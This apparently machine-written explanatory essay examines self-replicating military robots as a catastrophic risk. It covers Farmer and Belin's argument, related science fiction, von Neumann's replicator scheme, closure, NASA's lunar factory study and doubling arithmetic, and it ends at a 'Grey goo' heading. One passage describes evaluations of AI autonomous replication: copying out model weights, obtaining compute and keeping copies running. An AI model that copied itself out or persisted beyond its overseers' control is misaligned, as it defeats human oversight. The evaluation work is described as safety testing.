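# Self-replicating military robots as a catastrophic risk

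## The argument and where it came from

A self-replicating military robot would be a weapon that builds working copies of itself from the materials around it. Nobody has built one. Science-fiction writers used the idea in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1990 the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin argued that it was a real danger and hoped governments would prevent it by treaty. They discuss the weapons in only one paragraph, which contains most of an argument (Farmer and Belin 1990, in *Artificial Life*).

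Farmer and Belin wrote *Artificial Life* (1991) for a two-day conference marking the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday, which Caltech's magazine covered in *Where Are Our Efforts Leading?* (Engineering & Science, 1989). Gell-Mann had asked where the speakers' work would lead in fifty to a hundred years. Farmer and Belin answered that it would lead to artificial life, by which they meant organisms that people design at first and that then reproduce and evolve into something else. They thought this would probably be the most significant event since the emergence of human beings, with effects that could exceed those of nuclear weapons. The paper was published in the proceedings of the second Artificial Life conference.

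Their broad category includes computer viruses, bacteria with engineered genomes and human beings with edited genes, as well as robots of metal and silicon. Most of the paper is about what life is and how soon people might create it. The war machines come near the end, where Farmer and Belin ask what creating life would mean for humanity.

### Two futures

Farmer and Belin thought that humans might be the first species to create its own successor. The successors may be "cold and malevolent" if people fail as creators, or could be "glorious, enlightened creatures", much wiser and more intelligent than any human, if they succeed. Farmer and Belin compared the good outcome to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which children acquire telepathy and grow so far beyond their parents that the parents are proud of them but sad to have no part in what comes next.

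From here on, a *successor mind* means an artificial mind that people create in the hope that it will carry on what they value after they are gone. The "glorious, enlightened" creatures are successor minds that turned out well. A robot tank, however clever, is not a successor mind, because nobody builds a tank with that hope.

They argue that the purpose for which people build the first artificial organisms will decide between the two futures. People will choose the organisms' form and innate drives, at least at first. Machines built for productive work may bring great wealth and, in time, great intelligence, while those built for war will start out with the drives of war.

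According to the paragraph on war, artificial organisms would be extremely useful to armies, for anything from battlefield robots to satellite warfare. One can only hope that treaties will suppress these uses before they occur. Experience with nuclear weapons has shown how hard it is politically to agree to dismantle weapons that already exist. With self-reproducing war machines, even an agreement might come too late, because the machines may be out of anyone's control and "dismantling them may become impossible". An escalated war between artificial armies "would certainly end by destroying the participants themselves" and would give rise to life forms that might be "even more hostile and destructive than their human ancestors".

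The participants destroyed in that sentence are the people and states that fight the war, and the machines outlive them. The phrase about "human ancestors" rules out the reading in which the two robot armies also destroy each other. There are respectable reasons to expect that outcome, but it is a separate claim and would need its own evidence.

Farmer and Belin also hedge unevenly. They write that dismantling "may" become impossible and that the survivors "might" be worse than their makers, but they call the destruction of the participants "certain", the one claim for which they offer no argument. It is not obviously true, since one side could win early, or both could stop building once they saw the danger. Farmer and Belin did say at the close that they had been intentionally provocative and that their vision of the future might not be accurate, so perhaps the word "certain" should not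 be given too much weight.

A deeper difficulty is the tension between two of Farmer and Belin's claims. They say that the makers' purposes will shape the machines, but also that artificial organisms will evolve extremely fast into something other than their initial form. If the second claim is right, it is unclear why the original drives would last. Later generations could be vicious or harmless whether the first machines were built for peaceful mining or for war. Farmer and Belin's best reply probably draws on their view that later generations would be partly designed. A machine that designs its offspring to serve its current aims would tend to pass those aims on, whereas random copying errors would not tend to preserve them. Farmer and Belin do not make this reply, and it works only for machines clever enough to design their offspring.

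Not everyone at the time thought the good future was desirable. *Artificial Life in the Process of Evolution* (1990), a Los Angeles Times column on the Artificial Life conference of February 1990, quoted Farmer on the "glorious, enlightened" successors and on the "shallow anthropocentrism" of those who shun artificial life. The columnist replied, "Just call me a shallow anthropocentrist." He was happy for people to study artificial life and use the resulting technology, but he thought software that superseded humanity would be as threatening as the atomic bomb, which also came out of Los Alamos. For him, both the peaceful and the military futures end badly. A reviewer in Times Higher Education objected instead to the belief that a suitably programmed computer can be alive, and counted Farmer and Belin's forecast among the most provocative of the "hubristic claims" of researchers who hold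 it. This objection does little to weaken the paragraph on war, because whether a self-copying weapon is dangerous doesn't depend on whether anyone calls it alive.

### What counts as a self-replicating weapon

A *self-replicating machine*, or *replicator*, is a machine or group of machines that builds working copies of itself from materials around it. A robot that assembles copies from crates of finished motors and circuit boards replicates only in a limited sense, and it stops when the crates run out. A robot that starts from scrap or ore has to do far more of the work, but its supplies are far harder to cut off. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a history of the subject by the artificial-life researchers Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, describes a general trade-off in which a machine that can leave more of the job to its environment can be simpler but can reproduce in fewer places.

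The opening chapter of the same history, *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), sorts these machines by what they can do besides copy themselves. A "standard-replicator" makes faithful copies. An "evo-replicator" makes copies with heritable variations, so the line can adapt over generations. A "maker-replicator" produces other goods on command as well as copies of itself, and its designers usually regard evolution as a danger that the design should prevent. An army would presumably want a maker-replicator that could produce ammunition, for example, and would never evolve. Farmer and Belin worry that the army would end up with one that evolves anyway.

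Two other kinds of weapon are easy to confuse with a replicator. One is the *autonomous weapon*. Once launched, it finds, tracks, selects and attacks targets without human supervision, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. The term refers to how the weapon fights, not how it is made, so a weapon that people assemble by hand can still be autonomous.

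A weapon made in an automated factory also differs from one that reproduces itself. Farmer and Belin mention the Macintosh computer, which was then made with almost no human labour, as an early case of machines producing machines, but a Macintosh cannot make a Macintosh factory. Likewise, a drone made in a plant without workers could not build another plant. If an enemy bombs the plant, the supply of drones ends, and until then output rises only as fast as people add plants. A weapon that reproduces has no such single point of failure, because every copy, or every small group of copies, can start production again somewhere else.

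The line between the last two is blurred, which is why the definition includes the words "a group of machines". A complex could mine, smelt, and assemble both drones and more complexes like itself. No drone in it could copy itself, but the complex as a whole would be a replicator. A replicator could also fall short of being an autonomous weapon, if it multiplied by itself but held fire until an officer gave the order. An essay in the archive of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, lists manufacturing based on self-replicating systems separately from any military production that advanced AI has fully automated, and argues that either would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable. So an army can get much of the military benefit, and much of the strategic trouble, without replication.

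Farmer and Belin's scenario differs from *grey goo*, an idea from the debate over nanotechnology in which microscopic replicators convert the living world into copies of themselves. Their examples are robots and satellites large enough to see and shoot at, and their catastrophe begins when a government decides to build an army. Grey goo, which people tend to bring up whenever self-replicating machines are discussed, usually starts with an accident and requires no war or enemy. A military replicator could in principle be microscopic, in which case the two scenarios would overlap, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

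### Butler, Campbell and Dick

The idea that machines might reproduce is older than the idea that they might evolve. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) trace the first idea to the late 1600s and to arguments over René Descartes' view of animals as machines. The second idea came only after Charles Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859, and Taylor and Dorin find that several writers discussed it within a few years.

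Samuel Butler, an English author then living in New Zealand, was the earliest of these. His letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. He observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that we "are ourselves creating our own successors". At first this did not worry him much, because machines that needed people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring would have reason to treat people kindly. Humans would live rather as horses and dogs live with humans now. Then he raised the possibility that machines might one day have reproductive organs of their own. Like Farmer and Belin later, Butler placed the danger at the point where machines no longer need people to multiply. As a remedy, he called in the same letter for the destruction of machines, according to an Ars Technica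 report that Slashdot reposted as *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*.

Nine years later, in the novel *Erewhon*, Butler added two ideas that still matter. Machines might reproduce collectively, as a society whose different members together build every machine in it. And ordinary commerce might improve their reproduction without any army being involved, since people keep finding it in their interest to make machines "breed better and better". The economist Alfred Marshall had described selection among self-replicating machines in a talk at Cambridge around 1867. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself with small accidental differences, and noted that those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest.

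American pulp magazines brought war into the idea. In John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), humans and intelligent machines live together in peace until a species from another solar system invades. The machines design a superintelligent machine to fight the invaders, and it leads to a series of better ones. The last of these drives the invaders off and remains as the only surviving species on Earth. The final two humans console themselves that evolution will go on in "a better flesh". War speeds up the design of machines in the story, as Farmer and Belin feared it would, but the result is a worthy successor. The story proves nothing about real machines, but it makes it easier to notice the 1990 paper's assumption that minds made for fighting will stay hostile after the fighting ends.

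Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) is much closer to what they fear. Near the end of a long war between East and West, the Western side builds killer robots to turn the war in its favor. Each generation is more sophisticated than the last, and the robots become able to repair and manufacture themselves. When they become too dangerous for their designers to go near, the designers leave them to reproduce alone. The robots then begin to design their offspring, and new kinds appear that pass for human beings and kill the soldiers of both armies. The story contains every step of the later argument except the successor minds. Dick also hints at the opposite ending when, in the last lines, the main character takes some comfort from the thought that one kind of robot has already built a bomb to use against the others.

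### The argument in steps

Farmer and Belin never set their case out in steps, and one step that the full argument needs is missing from their paper. A version that a reader can test looks something like this:

1. People can build machines that copy themselves from materials around them.
2. The copies can multiply fast enough to matter.
3. Some army or government would deploy them as weapons.
4. Once they were in the field, nobody could recall or dismantle them.
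5. Their descendants would change under *selection*, the process by which variants that copy themselves faster or survive longer become more common.
6. Simple replicators of this kind would displace the minds that people had designed as successors.

Farmer and Belin supported the first premise with a theoretical argument and a paper study. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out, in principle, how a machine could hold a description of itself and build a copy from spare parts. A NASA study group had concluded that 100 metric tons of equipment could start a self-copying aluminium mine on the Moon. But Farmer and Belin acknowledged that most of the self-reproducing patterns in their own field, all of them inside computers, broke at the slightest change. Thirty years later *The Next Evolution* still listed large mechanical replicators as unrealised.

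They said less about speed. They called the growth of the lunar mine "almost unlimited" but gave no rate for it. Their example of rapid spread was the program that brought computers to a standstill at many American universities and laboratories in 1988, but software, unlike a robot, doesn't need to find metal to copy itself. Taylor and Dorin describe the general pattern, in which one machine becomes two, then four, and so on. Thirty doublings turn one machine into about a billion, but how soon that happens depends on how long each doubling takes. At a day each, thirty doublings take a month. At ten years each, they take three centuries, which is too slow to affect a war that was under way when they began.

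In the paper, Farmer and Belin support the third premise by appealing to military usefulness and to a Stanisław Lem novel whose plot they found "all too believable". Usefulness may be enough to get a weapon built, but self-replicating robots should be compared with the alternatives, most obviously an automated factory.

The fourth premise mixes two obstacles. Governments may fail to agree on getting rid of the machines, or they may agree and find that they can't do it. Only the second, technical obstacle is specific to replicators, and whether it arises depends on the design. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the robots surround their makers but will die out without a formula that the makers hold. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes a similar later proposal by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two writers on molecular manufacturing. People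 would keep control of the machines' raw materials or of their control systems, and the law would prohibit any physical replicator that is not inherently safe. An army has a motive to avoid building in such a dependency, because an enemy could attack it.

Farmer and Belin defend the fifth premise at most length, though in a different form from the one listed. They distinguish Darwinian evolution, in which selection acts on random copying errors, from Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on traits they have acquired. They expected artificial organisms to evolve mostly in the Lamarckian way, by deliberately changing their own blueprints, and therefore much faster than animals do. The two accounts are compatible, since selection can act on both designed and accidental variants, but a weapon that redesigned itself would need something like an engineer's abilities rather than just an imperfect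 copying process. Researchers also disagree about whether a replicator must change at all. The NASA group thought that any machine able to reproduce in a largely unstructured environment would probably need to be capable of some self-reprogramming, while Freitas and Merkle thought that replicators could be designed to be inherently unable to evolve.

The sixth premise, that simple, fast machines would beat complex, wise ones, is missing from Farmer and Belin's paper. They treat enlightened successors and war machines as alternative futures, but both could exist at once, and then it would matter which lasted. If anything, their paper gives reason to doubt the premise, since they expected economic and political pressure to make artificial organisms more sophisticated.

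The premises also support different conclusions. For the warring sides to be destroyed, only the first three need to hold, plus an escalation that nobody stops. For a hostile population to outlast the war, the fourth must hold as well. The fifth makes that population unpredictable, and the sixth is needed only for the claim that it would deprive humanity of its successor minds. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that the first three are all true is then about 51%, falling to about 41% for the first four and about 26% for all six. Someone who thinks the full argument is unlikely to hold can therefore still be quite worried about the first part of it.

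The machine population might instead collapse. The machines might use up the materials or energy within their reach, accumulate copying errors until they no longer worked, or destroy one another, as Dick's robots were preparing to do. Collapse would make the sixth premise false unless the successor minds were already gone, and it would contradict Farmer and Belin's picture of a hostile new form of life that persists. It would not affect their claim about the participants, because war machines that died out after ten years could have killed the people who built them before then.

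## What a machine needs in order to build a copy of itself

The argument's first premise is that people can build machines that copy themselves from materials around them. John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that it is logically possible for a machine to build another as complicated as itself. How much of the work a real machine could do without human help is an engineering question, and nobody has come close to building one that does all of it.

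### Von Neumann's scheme

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the published report of NASA's 1980 summer study, lists several old arguments that machines cannot copy themselves. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, since an assembly line can build cars but no number of cars could build an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to work from, and because that description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

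Von Neumann got round the regress by having the machine use a single description in two ways. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out the scheme with letters:

- A is a *constructor*. Given the description of any machine, it builds that machine from a stock of parts.
- B is a *copier*. Given any description, it writes out a second one, whatever the marks mean.
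- C is a *controller*, which runs A and B in the right order and joins up the results.
- f(X) is the stored description of a machine X.

Suppose the combined machine A + B + C holds f(A + B + C), a description of itself. The controller first runs the copier, which produces a second f(A + B + C). It then runs the constructor, which reads the description as instructions and builds a new A, B and C. Finally, the controller attaches the second description to the new machine. There are now two complete sets of (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C), and each can repeat the process.

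The regress never starts, because f(A + B + C) describes only the three devices. It doesn't need to describe itself, since the copier copies it as a string of marks. In the same way, an office photocopier can duplicate its own manual even if the manual contains no picture of itself. Similarly, living cells copy their DNA when they divide and use it as instructions for making proteins. Von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

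The scheme is more elaborate than copying alone requires. The university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain that von Neumann considered self-replication by itself trivial, because crystals do it. He wanted to know what a machine would need for its descendants to evolve. A stored description meets that need, because the copier passes on any change to it and every later constructor builds the altered machine. Damage to the machine itself, such as a bent arm, is not inherited. This does not establish whether a typical change to the description would improve the machine or wreck it.

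Von Neumann described the process in two settings. In the informal version, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up one part at a time, throws it back if it is not the one its memory tape calls for, and continues until it can join the right parts together. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape onto the offspring's blank tape and switches the offspring on. It is hard to prove anything about this version, so von Neumann moved to a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. On the grid he could prove that a pattern can build a copy of itself.

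The proof shows that self-copying is not contradictory. It is much less useful to an engineer, because a square on the proof's grid becomes a working component as soon as it receives the right signals, while steel has to be shaped into parts.

The sea of parts also gives the machine much of what it needs ready-made. Von Neumann knew this, and *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, quotes his 1949 advice to choose parts "neither too large nor too small". Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that only has to push a fuse into an otherwise finished robot to "reproduce". At the other extreme, a designer who tried to account for the position of every atom would have too much detail to manage, and even living things do not carry instructions that fine. A report that a machine has copied itself therefore means little unless we know what parts it was given.

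### Closure

A replicator's *closure* is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply without outside help. Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into three requirements. For closure of matter, the system has to extract the right materials, turn them into every part it contains and assemble the parts. For closure of energy, it has to generate enough power in a form its machines can use. For closure of information, it has to direct the whole process itself. A factory that makes all its own parts and power but needs engineers to steer its robots by radio lacks only closure of information. A fully closed system still takes in ore and sunlight from outside, but its machines collect them without anyone's help.

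The system must be able to make every kind of part it contains, and to make enough of each quickly enough. If a workshop could make every kind of bearing it contained, but only one bearing a month, a copy that needed fifty would take at least fifty months to build.

A high percentage can also mislead. Take a 100-tonne system with 96% closure by mass. Every copy needs 4 tonnes of parts that somebody else has made. Growing from one unit to 1,024 means making 1,023 copies, so the imports come to 1,023 × 4, or about 4,100 tonnes. The same sum for other levels of closure gives:

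| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Imports to reach 1,024 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 102 tonnes |

Half of the imports go into the last doubling, when 512 units build 512 more. In other words, the demand for imports doubles each time the population does. If the supplier can send only 40 tonnes a year, a system with 96% closure can add only ten units a year, however quickly its machines could otherwise work. Explosive growth therefore needs either very high closure or a supplier whose own output keeps doubling. (Some designers would leave a part out on purpose, as a means of control.)

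It is tempting to think that a system at 96% has nearly arrived and needs only a few more machines to close the gap. But those machines have parts of their own, and the system has to make those too. Suppose a designer starts with a list of 1,000 parts and finds that the equipment for making them contains 500 parts not yet on the list. The equipment for making those adds 250 more, then 125, and the list settles at about 2,000. In general, if each part brings in r new ones on average, a list of N parts grows to

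N × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = N / (1 − r), provided that r is less than 1.

If r is 0.9, the list ends up ten times as long as it began, and if r is 1 or more, it grows without limit. Freitas and Gilbreath make this point qualitatively and describe the practical work as a cycle in which engineers fill one gap, look for the new gaps this opens, and repeat.

Industry as a whole, with people in it, already has closure, since every machine came from other machines and human labour. Freitas and Gilbreath also report an argument by two engineers, Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro. They argue, roughly, that a finite set of machines can make every existing machine, because existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part and a finite number of operations can make those parts. This is true but of limited use, because the set might be as large as the industry of a continent. Freitas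 and Gilbreath concede that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

The first premise depends heavily on how small a closed system can be, which is unknown. If one could weigh 100 tonnes, an army could hide it in a valley and let it spread. If the smallest closed system covers thousands of square kilometres and includes mines, refineries and chip plants, it is an industrial region that an enemy could easily find.

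### NASA's lunar factory

NASA's study group spent about ten weeks in the summer of 1980 trying to design a closed system small enough to launch. The proposed factory would land on the Moon, make useful goods from lunar soil and build more factories.

In the group's most detailed version, robots leave the landing craft and put up a small solar array and some radio beacons for navigation. Mining robots level the ground, and five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. The finished factory is a disc 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells. Front loaders bring in soil, a chemical section separates it into the elements the factory needs, a fabrication section casts and cuts parts, and an assembly section turns the parts into machines. Unpacking takes a year, and then the factory can start to enlarge or copy itself.

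Writers often quote the study's 100-tonne "seed" and one-year replication time, but the group largely chose these numbers rather than derived them. It chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could foresee launching that much, roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, and partly because the agency's former head had already used the figure in public. Some of the equipment would also have been hard to shrink further. The group chose one year "for similar reasons".

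It then checked the assumptions by adding up the equipment a factory would need to make 100 tonnes of its own components a year. The total was 63 to 146 tonnes, with a power demand of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The estimate for the chemical section alone ran from 15 to 76 tonnes. The assumptions were consistent with these estimates, but the ranges are so wide that quite different assumptions would have been too. Freitas and Gilbreath call the values "only crude estimates" and the design a proof of principle. On the assumed timetable, one seed would become 1,024 units after 11 working years.

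The closure figure of 90 to 96% sometimes cited for the lunar factory comes from earlier studies of manufacturing in space that did not involve replication. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group's design goal was 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information, since people on Earth might still run the factory by remote control.

For materials, the group did an actual calculation. It defined an *extraction ratio*, the mass of soil that the factory must process to get enough of some element for one kilogram of finished machine:

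R = O / (E × I)

O is the fraction of the machine that consists of the element, I is the fraction of the soil that does, and E is the efficiency of extraction, which the group put at 0.93. Iron makes up about 13% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a machine that is half iron needs only about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up about 14 parts per million. A machine that is just 1% copper would need some 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram, nearly all of it for the copper. (The machines in these two examples are invented, but the soil figures are the study's.)

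If the factory extracts its elements one after another from the same soil, the scarcest one determines how much soil it must process, so the amount depends heavily on the factory's design. A factory with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of itself. The group's own simplified design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. Its wires, for instance, were aluminium insulated with spun basalt. Every design the group examined reached 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, but the last few percent multiplied that amount by ten or even a thousand. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and send the rest from Earth.

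All this concerns elements, which the factory would still have to turn into parts such as motors. A rigorous case for closure of parts would need a list of every screw, washer and spring in the factory, and evidence that the factory could make the required number of each within a year. The group acknowledged this in its discussion of fabrication and offered a plausibility argument instead. It concluded that complete closure is achievable in principle, but that partial closure may be more practical in the near term. That seems a fair reading of its evidence. The group looked for a fundamental obstacle and found none, but it didn't produce a design that anyone could build from.

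The group's view of computing has held up well. It estimated that a full description of the factory would take about 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Storing f(A + B + C) is no longer much of a problem, but writing it and making a constructor that can carry it out would be difficult.

### The parts that are hardest to make

A nearly closed system still has to import some parts, which engineers call "vitamin parts" because the system needs them in small amounts and cannot make them. Freitas and Gilbreath name microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These items weigh little, so a system that cannot make them can still produce 96% of its own mass, but a machine will not work without its processor.

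Bearings and instruments are difficult to make because they must be accurate. A worn or crude machine tool tends to make cruder parts, and if each machine built the next slightly less accurately, the line would soon stop working. To prevent this, the system has to measure its output with instruments at least as accurate as the parts, and it has to make those instruments too. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, the engineer Alex Ellery calls near-100% closure the most critical issue for self-replication and points out that the factory has to manufacture every tool it uses as well as every component.

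Chips are harder to make. They require very pure materials, very clean rooms, a long series of chemical steps and very precise optical equipment, and most of the equipment itself contains chips. For electronics, r in the formula above is likely to be close to 1 or higher. NASA's group included a chip plant in its seed, at an estimated 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts, which is probably the most optimistic entry in the design. A single machine for printing today's finest chips weighs more than the group's entire factory.

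A self-replicating machine doesn't need the most advanced chips. Circuits with much larger features are easier to make and can run a motor or a simple robot arm. But they make slower computers, and a factory that has to diagnose its own faults and direct hundreds of robots needs a powerful one. Chips simple enough for the factory to produce may therefore be too slow to run it.

The gap may matter less for a weapon than for a lunar factory, at least at first. Suppose a 10-kilogram robot can make all of its parts except 100 grams of electronics and bearings. One tonne of those parts would be enough for 10,000 copies, and a single truck could deliver it. With a stockpile, an army could produce a great many machines from a replicator with 99% closure. It would need the last 1% only for machines meant to keep replicating after the stockpile ran out, the kind that Farmer and Belin feared.

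Unlike the Moon, Earth also has wrecked vehicles, domestic appliances and discarded telephones, which contain motors, bearings and processors that human industry has already made. A machine that could use these parts would have a much richer *feedstock*, meaning the matter that a replicator turns into copies, than any soil. But it would have to identify thousands of different components, test them and get them to work in a design they weren't made for. And if its makers' industry had collapsed in the war, the supply would be finite, though possibly large. The closure calculations for the Moon don't include salvage, so in this respect they may be too pessimistic for Earth.

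### What people have built

NASA's group proposed to develop the lunar factory in phases, which are useful for judging the machines that people have built since. In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from parts and subassemblies that people supply, loads its program into the copy and switches it on. The copy then has to do the same, to show that it has inherited the ability. In phase B, the robot also makes useful products. In phase C, it gets only bars, sheets and ingots, so it has to make the parts and the machines that make them. In phase D, it gets only ore and soil. Only a machine that passed phase D would fully match the first premise, although one that copied itself from scrap metal would be somewhere between C and D.

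In the earliest physical demonstrations of self-replication, ready-made parts made up nearly the whole machine, so the demonstrations were closer to models of the idea than to factories. In the late 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose made blocks that, when he shook them in a tray, hooked together into copies of a pair he had already linked. The American chemist Homer Jacobson did something comparable with model railway cars on a track.

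In the early 2000s, Gregory Chirikjian and Jackrit Suthakorn at Johns Hopkins University built a LEGO robot that assembled a copy of itself from modules people had prepared, with motors and control electronics already inside. In NASA's terms, it belongs to phase A. Freitas and Merkle remark that the robot copied itself anomalously fast for its weight, and they list features other than size that affect copying speed, including the number of parts, the extent to which the machine must make its components from disordered material, and how much of the control it can leave to outside systems. Most of these features made copying easier for the LEGO robot, so its speed is not a good guide to how fast a machine could copy itself from scrap.

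RepRap, an open-source project that began in Britain in 2005, designs 3D printers that can print many of the plastic parts for another RepRap. People supply the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic filament, and put the printer together by hand. The LEGO robot could assemble parts but couldn't make them. A robot that could do both, printing its own frame and fitting it together, would be a real advance, but it would still depend on people for the motors and chips.

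*Xenobots* are clumps of frog cells, less than a millimetre across, that researchers shape into swimming bodies. In a 2021 survey of their field, Carlos Gershenson and Jitka Čejková wrote that xenobots could neither replicate nor evolve. Later that year, a team including researchers at the University of Vermont and Tufts University reported that xenobots could replicate in a limited way. Xenobots swimming in a dish of loose frog cells pushed the cells into heaps, and some of the heaps developed into new xenobots that could do the same. The process died out after a few rounds. The xenobots did not have to build anything nearly as complicated as themselves, because their ready-made parts were living cells, each of which already contains its own constructor, copier, controller and description. They also could not have replicated outside a dish that people had stocked with cells.

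In 2025 engineers at Columbia University described robots that grow by absorbing modules. Each module is a bar that can lengthen and shorten and has magnetic connectors at its ends. The bars joined into larger shapes, and a robot made from several bars could add another and move better as a result. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper on the lunar factory, distinguish growth, in which a machine adds to its own mass, from replication, in which it completely manufactures another machine. By this definition the Columbia robots grew but did not replicate, because they took in modules with motors, batteries and electronics already in place, and the total number of modules stayed the same. This ability might still be useful to an army, since a damaged machine could repair itself from the remains of others.

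All these machines had help with the most difficult parts, and even the best of the robots did a kind of assembly that NASA's group placed at the beginning of its programme. More than forty years later, nobody has completed phases C and D. This doesn't show that they are impossible, because few people have had a commercial reason to try. It is nearly always cheaper to buy a motor than to build a machine that makes motors as well as copies of itself. An army might have a non-commercial reason to try.

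### Robots that build robots

Factories where robots help make robots are an old idea too. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company FANUC announced in 1980, in which industrial robots would make other industrial robots "virtually without human intervention". FANUC expected the plant to produce about $70 million of output in its first year with 100 supervisory staff. Japan's trade ministry had earlier supported a study of an unmanned factory that would need a crew of ten instead of about 750 workers, and the study's stated goals included self-reproduction.

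Gershenson and Čejková, by contrast, wrote in 2021 that factories where robots construct other robots had never existed outside science fiction. The two accounts probably don't contradict each other, because they seem to describe different kinds of factory. FANUC's plan covered the machining and assembly of robots inside a plant that people would build, supervise and supply. The factories in *R.U.R.*, which Gershenson and Čejková had in mind, make a new population of workers more or less from raw matter.

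One test of where a real factory falls between these two is what would happen if deliveries stopped. If robots do all the assembly but the chips, bearings, magnets and steel arrive by lorry, production ends when the stores run out. The share of factory-floor work that robots do measures how much labour the plant saves, and a plant with no workers could still have very low closure. It also matters whether the robots could build a second plant. FANUC expected its factory to expand, "perhaps using some of its own manufactured robots", which would be a modest step in that direction.

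Freitas and Zachary saw another way such factories might lead towards replication. Robots that make robots lower the price of robots, cheaper robots are worth using for more tasks, and the extra demand pays for further automation. If this went on long enough, people might close the remaining gaps one at a time, for ordinary commercial reasons, without anybody deciding to build a replicator. Engineers planning for the Moon now often take the same gradual approach. One proposal would start with about 12 tonnes of remotely operated equipment and raise its closure in stages over some 20 years.

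### Why copying software is so much easier

Freitas and Zachary noted in 1981 that people had already written self-copying programs in many languages. Copying a program takes almost no resources, because computers routinely read files and write them elsewhere.

Interest in self-replicating software has grown with AI systems that can operate computers on their own. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook (Grey and Segerie, 2025), includes autonomous replication among the dangerous capabilities of AI and observes that a system that gets better at writing code might also write code to replicate itself. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for this ability. The tests cover obtaining money and computing power, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting the copy to run on another computer, and keeping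 it running. The leading models of the time could do many of the separate tasks, such as renting a cloud computer, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that those models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly. AI has advanced a good deal since, so the failures of 2025 are weak evidence of what the best systems can do in 2026.

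Even a perfect score, however, would not support the first premise in the way it might seem to. In von Neumann's terms, a program that spreads from one computer to another does only the copier's part of the work. Chip plants and electronics factories run by people have already done the constructor's part, which is to produce the new body. If an AI system copied itself onto every computer in the world, the number of computers would not change. A program's closure of matter is zero, and software tests cannot measure anything else about closure of matter.

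For closure of information, NASA's group took a fully autonomous lunar factory as its main case, with control from Earth as an alternative, and judged that existing or foreseeable computers could supply the processing power and memory. A controller must also diagnose breakdowns, which takes more than power and memory. An AI system that can keep itself running on unfamiliar computers for months is a more plausible candidate for that job than any program from 1980. Progress in AI may therefore be closing the information gap, one of the three, without narrowing the gap in matter.

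The two gaps are connected because advanced AI runs on advanced chips, which are the parts a replicator is least able to make. An army could avoid putting such chips in every machine by keeping the AI at a central site and sending instructions by radio to simple robots with simple electronics. Freitas and Merkle discuss a similar arrangement for very small machines under the name "broadcast architecture". This would make copying much easier, but the enemy could bomb the transmitter or jam the signal. The army's own engineers would also have a way to switch the robots off.

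## How fast replicators could spread, and what would slow them

How dangerous a replicator would be depends heavily on its *doubling time*, the time its population takes to double. Published estimates range from about 100 seconds, for a hypothetical machine smaller than a bacterium, to a year or two, for heavy industry run by robots. All are calculations, because nobody has a replicator to measure.

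### The arithmetic of doubling

If a population starts with N₀ machines and doubles every T, then after a time t it contains

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

machines, provided that nothing runs short. The formula works for total mass too.

A replicator weighing one gigadalton (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, roughly the mass of a billion hydrogen atoms) would need about 109 doublings for its descendants to weigh 10¹⁵ kilograms, about as much as all the carbon in living things. If each doubling took 100 seconds, this 6 × 10³²-fold increase would take about three hours. A population that started with a single one-tonne robot and doubled every year would take 30 years to reach a billion tonnes, or about half a year of the world's steel output.

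The robot's size gives it only a brief lead. It starts out 6 × 10²⁰ times heavier than the tiny machine, but the tiny machine makes up the difference in 69 doublings, which take under two hours.

Exponential growth also leaves little time between the first visible signs of replicators and their reaching full numbers. A population is at about a thousandth of its final size ten doublings before it reaches that size. A government that notices the replicators at that point has ten years to respond if they double every year, and about 17 minutes if they double every 100 seconds.

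The formula assumes that every machine can find materials and energy. If the machines in the middle have used up everything around them, only those at the edge can still copy themselves. If the machines cover a disc whose edge advances at a steady speed, their population grows with the square of time, which is far slower than doubling at regular intervals.

### Grey goo

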